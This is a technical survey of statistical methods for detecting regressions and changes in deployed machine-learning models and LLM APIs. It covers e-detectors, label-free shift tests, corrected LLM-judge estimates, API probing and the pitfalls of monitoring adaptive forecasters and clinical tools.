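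They demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They looked for a rise in the team's average points difference from −1 or below to above 1, and assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm went off during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team in 2014.

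A team using an e-detector of this kind still has to say which results are acceptable. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove this requirement. Their method raises an alarm only when the data are hard to reconcile with every constant distribution under consideration. But a regression present from the first observation looks like a normal, constant stream, so the method can't detect it, which is another reason to keep a frozen reference.

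E-detectors are related to e-processes, which measure evidence in a similar way but with a fixed limit on false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor based on an e-process kept false alarms within its limit and detected all the changes tested, while a well-calibrated classical method missed a subtle one. Farran uses an e-process to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. It detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data.

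### Limiting any false alarm, or limiting how often they come

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM and e-detectors instead control the average run length, so false alarms may still happen but are far apart on average.

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes later changes slower to detect, because the monitor has to spread that probability over all future observations. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) describes a scheme in which a change at observation $\nu$ may require extra evidence of about $\ln(\nu(\nu+1))$. For the running example's slice and a 5% limit, the delay would be about 300 cases if the change came after 1,000 cases, and 550 if it came after a million. A monitor that controls average run length would take about 250 cases either way. The stricter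 limit therefore suits a canary test that lasts a few days, while controlling average run length is more practical for a monitor that runs for years.

But average run length can hide a high chance of an early false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a rule that raises a false alarm at the first observation half the time and at the seventh otherwise, which gives an average run length of four. An e-detector with threshold $b$ limits the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations to $t/b$, so a threshold of one million allows at most a 1% chance in the first 10,000.

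Some teams may prefer to accept more false alarms early on. In another of Ramdas's examples, the average run length is 100 and the change is one standard deviation. A rule with a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation detects a change already present at that observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a rule whose false-alarm rate is constant. However, the worst-case average delay rises from 10.8 to 11.5 observations. This could suit a team that restarts its monitor after every release, when a regression is most likely.

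### False discoveries across many live streams

A team with 200 slice monitors needs to know which slices have changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged slices (the false discovery rate), is difficult to apply to live streams. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that, in the worst case, any monitor with a finite average run length has a false discovery rate of 100%. This happens when nothing ever changes and engineers wait for the first alarm, because every flagged stream is then a false discovery.

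Limiting the false discovery rate at each fixed time can still leave a high chance of a false alarm over time. In 3,000 simulations with 100 unchanged streams, a method that used a 5% limit raised a false alarm within 400 observations 91% of the time.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the false discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time. If this ratio is at most $\alpha$, a team that monitors for up to 400 observations can keep the false discovery rate within 5% by setting $\alpha=0.05/400$. It can also stop at any moment in that period. Their procedure runs an e-detector on each of $K$ streams, sorts the values $M^{[1]}\ge M^{[2]}\ge\dots$, and finds the largest $r$ for which

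$$M^{[r]}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

It then flags the top $r$ streams. When many streams have changed, each needs less evidence.

They tested this on 100 streams, with changes of half a standard deviation in 10 or 50 of them. The table shows the average number of observations after the change before a method had flagged 80% of the changed streams:

| Method | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | 10 streams changed | 50 streams changed |
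|---|---|---|---|
| New procedure | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Fixed threshold for 100 streams | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate monitors, no correction for the number of streams | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |

A correction for the number of streams prevented nearly all the false alarms but delayed detection by 9 to 24 observations. Methods that report only that something has changed, without identifying the streams responsible, are usually faster because they can combine weak evidence from many streams.

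The new procedure allows streams to depend on one another, as long as each e-detector's guarantee still holds when someone uses all the streams to decide when to stop. A correct alarm can still mislead engineers when slices overlap. If an update damages only long Portuguese requests, the error rate also rises for long requests as a whole, and an alarm on that slice could send engineers looking for a fault that affects long requests in every language.

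### Which changes can any monitor detect?

In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) works out which changes are detectable when observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. There must be a list of events, countable but possibly infinite, each involving a fixed number of observations. For every harmful distribution, at least one event on the list must be more likely under that distribution than under any acceptable one. If such a list exists, a monitor can have a delay that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the run length. Otherwise, no monitor that also limits early false alarms can achieve this for all the harmful distributions.

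In the running example, a wrong answer in the slice is such an event, because its probability is 20% after the update and at most 10% under acceptable conditions. If the team records only whether each answer was right, and gains elsewhere exactly cancel the loss, the results have the same distribution before and after the update, so no such event exists and a better algorithm would not help. Recording which slice each request belongs to makes the regression detectable.

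The theorem assumes independent observations, but one user's requests are often related, and an adaptive system's results can depend on its own earlier updates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each new result depends on past ones, which requires a model of normal dependence.

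## What can be monitored when correct answers arrive late or never?

CUSUM and e-detectors need a label for every case they count, and many live systems don't get one in time. A bank learns whether a loan was a good risk only years later, a hospital waits weeks to see whether a patient returns, and nobody marks most chatbot answers as right or wrong. Operators then have to monitor other signals. It helps to ask separately whether the inputs have changed, whether quality has fallen, and whether the model itself has changed, because a yes to one is only weak evidence about the others.

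### Changes in the inputs

Every request includes an input, so inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a drift detector tested on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. Without using correct diagnoses, the detector condensed each image and the classifier's outputs into a list of numbers, then tested whether recent lists came from the same distribution as older ones. It detected the first COVID-19 wave after a delay, but the classifier's average AUC over all the conditions barely changed.

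By that average, the shift was harmless. But the average may have hidden some losses, since scores for individual conditions moved more than aggregate scores in simulated shifts.

The detector's sensitivity also had little relation to harm. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the detector reacted. When the researchers raised the share of men, the detector never found a significant change with 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with 4,000.

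Quality can also fall while the inputs stay the same. In August 2025, a compiler fault at Anthropic corrupted Claude's answers without changing what people asked, so monitoring their requests would not have detected the problem.

Input drift is more useful as a reason to check quality than as a measure of it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals re-evaluate a model when equipment, protocols or patients change. For continuous monitoring, it suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible, using the report as a substitute for the correct answer.

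### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to unlabelled data streams in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They train an error predictor, a separate model that estimates from each input how large the main model's error will be. Estimating the error can be easier than the main task because the predictor only has to recognise the kinds of case that the main model handles badly.

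Predicted errors are often inaccurate, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to flag cases, not to replace the true errors in the test. Using labelled data from before the release, they choose one threshold above which a true error counts as large and another above which a predicted error counts as a flag. They pick the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags.

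After release, the monitor tracks the share of cases flagged so far. Some flags are mistaken, so it subtracts the share of mistaken flags measured before release:

$$P_{\text{live}}(\text{large error})\;\ge\;P_{\text{live}}(\text{flag})-P_{\text{old}}(\text{mistaken flag}).$$

Suppose the error predictor used to flag 8% of cases correctly, because they had large errors, and 2% by mistake. It now flags 16% in total. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of cases, at least 14% of cases have large errors. The monitor compares this 14% with the old 8%, after allowing for chance, and raises an alarm if the rise exceeds a tolerance.

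The guarantee on false alarms depends on the assumption that mistaken flags don't become more common. That assumption fails if the new cases look difficult but are easy for the main model. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests, though they don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly.

In their largest experiment, the researchers trained models on four datasets after removing most of the data for some group, such as people above the median on one variable. They then gradually brought that group back, which produced more than 7,000 shifts. The error predictors were poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the flagging method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. These results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers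 judged each method against a version of itself that used the true errors, and those two versions disagreed about which shifts were harmful.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data from one US state to predict incomes, then applied them to other states and years. The flagging method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, although 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

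A more basic limitation is that the error predictor receives only the inputs, so its flags don't change if an update damages the main model or a server corrupts the model's answers. The method can show how changing inputs affect a fixed model, but it can't detect either of these faults. After each update, engineers need labelled results from the new version to retrain the error predictor.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

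A few labels remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) starts from the kind of bets described in the previous section, in which a gambler's money grows if errors become too common. An e-value is the amount of money the gambler has after starting with one dollar. If the error rate is acceptable, its expected value is at most one dollar.

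Let $e(Y)$ be the amount by which a case with true result $Y$ multiplies the money, and let $\hat Y$ be a cheap prediction of that result. The program obtains the true result for a randomly chosen share $\pi$ of cases. If $\xi$ is 1 for a labelled case and 0 otherwise, the new multiplier is

$$e(\hat Y)+\frac{\xi}{\pi}\big[e(Y)-e(\hat Y)\big].$$

On average $\xi/\pi$ equals 1, so the predictions cancel and the average multiplier is the one that full labelling would give.

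Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10% and people label 5% of cases. A small bet multiplies the money by 1.045 for a wrong answer and 0.995 for a right one. The corrected multipliers are:

| Predicted result | No label | Label shows a right answer | Label shows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.995 |
| Wrong | 1.045 | 0.045 | 1.045 |

When a label contradicts the prediction, the correction is 20 times the usual difference, because that label also stands in for 19 unlabelled cases.

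The bets have to be small because the money must never become negative. The earlier example used multipliers of 1.9 and 0.9. With 5% labelling, if the predictor expected a wrong answer and the label showed a correct one, the multiplier would be −18.1. In general, if the smallest and largest multipliers are $a$ and $b$, the labelling probability must be at least $1-a/b$. The program must also set that probability before seeing the label. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, and engineers can retrain the predictor as labels come in.

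Poor predictions delay the alarm. In the running example, where the slice's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the gambler needed about 310 labelled cases to reach a million dollars. If only 5% of cases are labelled and there are no predictions, getting that many labels takes about 6,200 cases. Perfect predictions would cut the total to about 2,900. But with a predictor that catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 5% of right ones, the gambler would need about 6,300 cases even with the best fixed bet, so the predictor would bring no benefit.

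Csillag and colleagues reported a larger gain when they monitored a model that identifies types of forest from satellite data. They labelled only 0.5% of cases and gradually corrupted the correct answers while leaving the satellite data unchanged, so an input monitor would have found nothing. Their method raised an alarm much sooner than a monitor that used the same labels without predictions. Using the predictions without correction raised an alarm even sooner, but before the error rate had exceeded the tolerance. When they made the change abrupt, their method detected it but the labels-only monitor did not.

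The gain was more modest in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, which applies a similar correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The researchers monitored a small language model using one true label and 15 labels from another model at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the extra labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

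### Complaints and model judges as biased labels

Complaints were an important early sign of Anthropic's faults, but the complaint rate depends on users' willingness to complain as well as on the error rate. Suppose users complain about 2% of wrong answers and 0.2% of right ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the complaint rate rises from 0.38% to 0.56%. A news story that made users 50% more likely to complain would raise the rate by almost the same amount, even if accuracy stayed at 90%.

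Language models that judge answers are biased too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two rates. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of right answers it approves, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge approves a share

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

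If a judge approves 90% of correct answers ($q_1=0.9$) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones ($q_0=0.7$), a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers the approval rate from 84% to 78%. The approval rate is below the accuracy both times, and it falls by 6 points instead of 10.

People can correct this by checking a random sample of the same answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple formula for $m$ checked answers:

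$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j-\text{human}_j),$$

where 1 means "right" and 0 means "wrong". Suppose the judge approves 78% of 10,000 answers from the slice. People check 200 of them at random and approve 160, while the judge approves 156 of the same 200. On average the judge is 2 points too low, so the corrected accuracy is 80%.

The standard error is about 2.7 points, barely below the 2.8 points from the 200 human checks alone. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would reduce it to 1.6 points, a precision that would otherwise take about 600 human checks. Complaints add almost nothing to the precision because users don't complain about most wrong answers. They are more useful for finding out what went wrong, but engineers can't estimate the error rate from complaints alone.

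Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Correction reduced the bias, but adding a judge never gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, adding GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision.

Judge scores need correction even when they are plentiful. In simulations reported by *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), standard tests on uncorrected scores produced false positives, while corrected tests kept them under control. The software it describes requires at least 15 human-labelled items because the correction works poorly with very few, but detecting most regressions takes far more. In the example above, 15 checks would give a standard error of nearly 10 points.

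Human checks made before an update can mislead after it. The table compares three corrections for the same slice. One reuses the average difference between judge and human from before the update, another reuses the judge's old sensitivity and specificity, and the third uses new human checks.

| Situation | True accuracy | Judge approves | Old average difference | Old sensitivity and specificity | New checks |
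|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 84% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After the update | 80% | 78% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| After an update that also makes wrong answers more persuasive | 80% | 84% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Lee and colleagues recommend correcting with sensitivity and specificity because this correction stays accurate when only the share of right answers changes. In the last row, the judge approves 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, and both old corrections hide the regression completely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the checked answers and the current ones can cause a bias that the paper's own diagnostics would not detect. The last column gives averages, and a real sample would vary around them, but people would at least be judging the new version's answers.

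### Probing a model from outside

People who use a model through a company's API can't inspect its weights or servers, but they can send the same request repeatedly and compare the responses. Running a large benchmark every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper signals.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an LLM API the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Along with the token, some services return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Most changes to a model's weights shift these numbers slightly, whatever the purpose of the change. The numbers also fluctuate when the model stays the same, because other users' requests and differences between servers affect rounding.

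The method therefore averages several responses from each period. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and the responses contain $k$ different tokens, it computes

$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a_i'\right|.$$

A permutation test then estimates how large $S$ would be by chance.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. The alterations include fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, removing weights, and adding random noise. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The AUC here is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

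| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1 prices. The intervals for the top two AUCs overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. It could detect a single fine-tuning step on one example, but had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

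Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a change-detection method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied.

If a small change to the model separates the two tokens' scores by $d$, the favoured token's probability becomes

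$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With $d=0.01$ and $T=1$, the probability moves from 50% to only 50.25%. At $T=0.001$ it moves to more than 99.99%. B3IT therefore uses the lowest available temperature, at which a tiny change can turn a mixture of two answers into one answer every time.

The program sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens, called border inputs. It then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs. Later checks use three responses to each. If the model hasn't changed and each input has two equally likely first tokens, the probability of three identical responses to one input is 1/4. The probability of this happening for all five inputs is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand, so that result would strongly suggest a change.

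On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single fine-tuning step. Across all kinds of change, its AUC was about 0.9 and it cost $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for up to 78% of 131 commercial services. Border inputs for one model were of little use for another, so someone has to search for new ones after a major change.

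### A detected change may be harmless

Both methods have detected apparent changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes across 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them involving open-weight models. Two companies declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. B3IT flagged eight changes across 53 services over 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

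None of this shows that quality fell, and the larger model may have been better for many users. One of the 37 changes altered the text of the returned tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest companies also change outputs through settings such as temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts. It tries to distinguish these changes, which tend to affect all responses, from secretly using a cheaper model for some requests, which makes individual responses look unusual. Even a confirmed substitution would not show that the answers were worse for a particular purpose. To find that out, a user has to score the new answers and compare them with the old ones.

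Probes can also miss a real change. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 15 probes would have only an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server even once. One-token probes would miss a change that affects only the length of answers, and would have missed Claude Code's caching bug, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A company could also recognise the probes and treat them differently, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

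### How often do outsiders learn of changes?

Probing would matter less if companies announced every change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies publish about the models they serve:

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| List which dated version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Have terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
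| Let outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety evaluation | 0 |

The changelogs covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. A company can also release many updates under one general name. DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months, but a developer who used that name and didn't read the notes could easily have missed them. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated model version its chatbot used.

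One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured disclosure practices at a single point in time and could not count unannounced changes, so the share of changes that outsiders hear about remains unknown.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. One of them, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a user who records the hash can return to the same version and compare it with a newer one.

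## Why is monitoring harder when the system keeps adapting?

Recording a version's hash helps only if that version stays in use for a while. An adaptive system may update itself after every observation, often using the same errors that its operators monitor, so its recent behavior is a poor baseline. In some settings, its predictions also change the outcomes used to judge it.

### Exchangeability, and how to bet against it

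Many monitors assume that observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, so the order carries no information. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, and so are a fixed model's errors on independent cases from an unchanging distribution. Errors that tend to grow over time are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would disrupt the trend.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, test this assumption with a conformal test martingale. (A martingale is a running total that is expected to stay level, like a gambler's money in a fair game.) The program gives each observation a score, such as the size of the model's error, and ranks it among all the scores so far. If $s_n$ is the newest score, one version of the rank is

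$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: s_i>s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n: s_i=s_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small $p_n$ means an unusually large error. If the scores are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to take any rank, so the values of $p_n$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

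A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that new errors will be large. One simple bet multiplies the money by $1.5-p_n$, which averages 1 if the ranks are evenly spread. If new errors fall in the top tenth, $p_n$ is about 0.05 and each observation multiplies the money by about 1.45, so the money passes $20 after nine observations. If the scores are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches $c$ dollars is at most $1/c$, so setting the alarm at $20 gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Unlike the e-detector bets described earlier, this bet doesn't require the team to specify an acceptable error rate.

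Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then monitored them on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 reds. With one common type of model and a threshold of $100, the median alarm came after 70 red wines.

The method has two weaknesses when it runs for a long time. The gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes and must win it back before an alarm can go off. Vovk and colleagues address this with versions of CUSUM. New scores also join the ranking, so a lasting change gradually comes to look normal. In one run, the gambler's money stopped growing about 900 wines after the switch to reds.

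*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents tests of exchangeability as a way to identify distribution shift while a learning algorithm is in use. But if the algorithm is still learning, its errors may change systematically even when the world does not, and then they are no longer exchangeable.

### One stream of errors for both learning and monitoring

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a forecasting system adapts to its errors and monitors itself with the same errors. The experiments used three frozen, pretrained forecasting models and five public data series covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each model predicted the next 96 values. An adapter corrected these forecasts by adjusting a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 steps, and a conformal test martingale monitored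 the adapter's errors.

The researchers ran three versions of this system on data with no added faults. Each of the 135 runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The live monitor had no formal guarantee because it compared each score with only the previous 250 and restarted after every alarm. But when the researchers replayed 180 saved runs through the textbook version of the monitor, it crossed its threshold in every run. Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in weather and traffic.

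A controlled test removed that doubt and isolated one cause. Take an hourly series. The forecast made at noon covers the next 96 hours, and the forecast made at one o'clock covers 95 of the same hours. One freak hour therefore raises 96 successive scores, and the gambler wins many bets on what is really a single event. If each score adds up squared errors over 96 hours of independent noise, the correlation between scores $k$ hours apart is

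$$\frac{96-k}{96},$$

or 0.99 for neighbours.

Han and colleagues simulated an unchanging environment and varied only whether successive forecasts shared their labels. The table shows how many of 60 runs crossed the threshold. If the scores were exchangeable, at most three runs should cross it on average. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random tie-breaks.

| | Fresh labels for every forecast | Overlapping labels |
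|---|---|---|
| Scores computed from the true forecast and noise level | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
| Scores from the learning adapter | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

Learning can also cause false alarms by itself. In another simulation, the adapter's initial estimate of the noise was too high and fell as it learned. Each score is a squared error divided by the estimated noise, so the average score rose from about 90 to 96, and the monitor flagged the adapter's improvement as drift. Every version that learned the noise level raised alarms in all 60 runs, unless the estimate had settled before monitoring began. Versions with a fixed noise level raised alarms in only one to three of the 60 runs. The changing noise estimate didn't explain the alarms on real data, which continued when the researchers held the noise level fixed.

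### Spacing the observations apart

Forecasts made 96 steps apart share no labels. In the controlled test, using only every 96th score restored the guarantee when the scores were computed from the true forecast and noise level. The guarantee is unproven for a learning adapter, because each score still depends on earlier labels through what the adapter has learned.

Spacing also helped on the real series. Han and colleagues compared spaced samples with equally large samples of consecutive scores. The textbook test crossed its threshold in 3% to 4% of the spaced samples and 63% to 67% of the consecutive ones.

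Spacing out the scores slows detection, since an hourly series then yields one score every four days. For the live monitor, spacing reduced the number of runs with alarms from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. Most of the fall in the number of alarms came from having fewer scores, because the alarm rate per score fell by only 17% to 42%.

Spacing also doesn't remove every kind of dependence. Unusual weather can last for days, so one forecast error may predict the next even if the forecasts share no labels. When the researchers scored only one of the 96 steps, which removes the direct overlap, the test still crossed its threshold in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on the step. When the test was run on the frozen models' errors, with no adapter involved, it crossed the threshold in all 45 runs. The alarms therefore didn't require adaptation, though adaptation made some of them worse.

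### Changes the adapter absorbed

A monitor can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real change. Han and colleagues introduced an artificial, lasting change, and the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps. The frozen model's error score was still 14 to 17 times its normal level 2,000 steps later. An e-detector applied to the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. When applied to the adapter's errors instead, it detected the change in none of the 45 runs.

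An adapter should adjust when the world has really changed. But if a broken sensor starts reporting values that are too high, the adapter learns to forecast those incorrect values, and its errors stay small, which hides the problem.

The study also compared this adapter with the frozen model under realistic feedback, where labels arrive only as time passes. The adapter had larger errors in 29 of 30 comparisons. The median increase in error was 34% when it used each value as it arrived and 60% when it waited for all 96.

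The adapter had done much better in an idealised test, beating the frozen model in 12 of 15 comparisons. That test revealed all 96 future values immediately after each forecast. Because 95 of them were also part of the next forecast's target, the adapter had already seen most of what it had to predict. A developer who used only this test would have released an adapter that made forecasts worse.

The adapter did help after the artificial change, when its errors under realistic feedback were 16% to 73% of the frozen model's on every series except weather. Most of the time, though, it lost more accuracy than it gained.

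### Automatic responses can cause the damage

When an alarm fired, the system multiplied its uncertainty about its learned settings by four. Higher uncertainty gives more weight to the latest errors. This helps after a lasting change but does harm after a few freak readings, because the system learns from them as if they would continue.

During a three-step disturbance in the weather series, the full system's errors grew out of control on two of the three forecasting models in every run of the idealised test. Across all series and conditions, 60 of 450 runs ended this way. Removing the reset while keeping the rest of the response reduced that number to one.

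With delayed labels, such breakdowns were rare, occurring in two of 450 runs with the reset and three of 450 without it. Even so, removing the reset reduced the error on the weather series in all 20 repeat runs of each forecasting model. A false alarm can cause a regression if it resets the model, rather than just wasting an engineer's time with a notification.

### How far these results carry over

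The study covers three forecasting models and five data series, mostly with one type of adapter. Many results come from three runs that differ only in their random choices. A second adapter, which learned by ordinary gradient steps, also produced alarms in every run. The overlap effect also appeared with forecasts of 24 and 192 steps.

The adapter's 29 losses are evidence against that adapter, not against adaptation in general. Han and colleagues also tested ORCA, an existing method for correcting the same kind of forecast. With delayed labels, ORCA reduced errors by 5% to 29% on every series except weather, where it had little effect.

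The overlap problem extends to any score whose successive values add up some of the same outcomes, because the same mathematics applies. For example, a team would have this problem if it tested a 30-day average every day and treated each value as fresh evidence, since successive values share 29 days. A chatbot whose answers people grade one at a time doesn't have this overlap, and the study provides little evidence about how often a monitor for that chatbot would fail.

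### A baseline that moves with the system

A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline, as can the release rule described earlier. Suppose a system loses 0.1 points of accuracy with each weekly update, and the team allows a drop of up to 0.5 points between the versions it compares. After 52 weeks the system has lost 5.2 points, but no update has exceeded the limit. If the team instead compared each version with a frozen copy of the first, the sixth update would exceed the limit, with a total loss of 0.6 points.

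Averaging over several earlier versions only partly solves this. If each update loses $d$ points and the baseline is the average of the last $k$ versions, the measured gap settles at

$$d\,\frac{k+1}{2}.$$

If each update loses 0.1 points, the current score stays 0.45 points below the average of the previous eight weeks, which is still within the tolerance. A conformal test that ranks new scores against a sliding window has the same weakness. Once Han and colleagues' live monitor had recorded 250 scores after a lasting change, its comparison window contained only scores from after the change.

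Noise limits how far the weekly tolerance can be tightened. If 2% of answers flip between right and wrong at each update, detecting a loss of 0.1 points takes about 157,000 paired cases, by the formula given earlier for McNemar's test. Detecting the accumulated loss of 5.2 points at the end of the year takes only about 440, even if 15% of answers have flipped since the first version.

A moving baseline is still good for catching sudden breaks, since it adjusts to harmless seasonal changes that would set off a fixed one.

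### When predictions change the outcomes

All these comparisons assume that the system didn't influence the labels, which is often wrong in medicine. For example, if a model warns that a patient may deteriorate, and doctors act and the patient recovers, the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call the doctors' actions confounding medical interventions. For a simple example, take 1,000 patients of whom 100 would deteriorate without the model's help. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its predictions stay equally good in every row of the table:

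| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Patients who still deteriorate | Measured sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 40 | 50% | 12.5% |

The model appears to perform worse as doctors prevent more harm. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the two measures in the last columns were off by about 40% and 65% of their true values once the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points. A team that trusted these figures might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

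One way around this is to hide the predictions for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on those patients. The predictions then can't influence the labels, but hiding them becomes hard to justify once the tool is part of standard care.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the second row, 40 of the 160 flagged patients deteriorated and treatment kept another 40 from deteriorating, so the corrected share is 80 of 160, or 50%. The correction recovered the true values in simulations. It depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can fully rule out bias in that estimate from hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. If so, the share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, and a hospital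 can monitor it directly.

Retraining on such outcomes can make the model itself worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A risk score identifies the danger, doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. A new score fitted to the old prescriptions and the new outcomes would underestimate how dangerous the drug is.

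Repeatedly updating a model can make its predictions swing back and forth. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and treatment cuts the risk for one group from 40% to 10%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat the group and 10% have the bad outcome. The second model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating and the rate returns to 40%. Each model fits its training data perfectly but is wrong as soon as doctors use it. In the analysis by Liley and colleagues, the risk score oscillates like this when reactions to it are strong, but settles at a value that already includes its own effect when they are mild. One remedy they discuss is a hold-out group whose care doesn't use the score, which raises the same ethical problem as hiding predictions.

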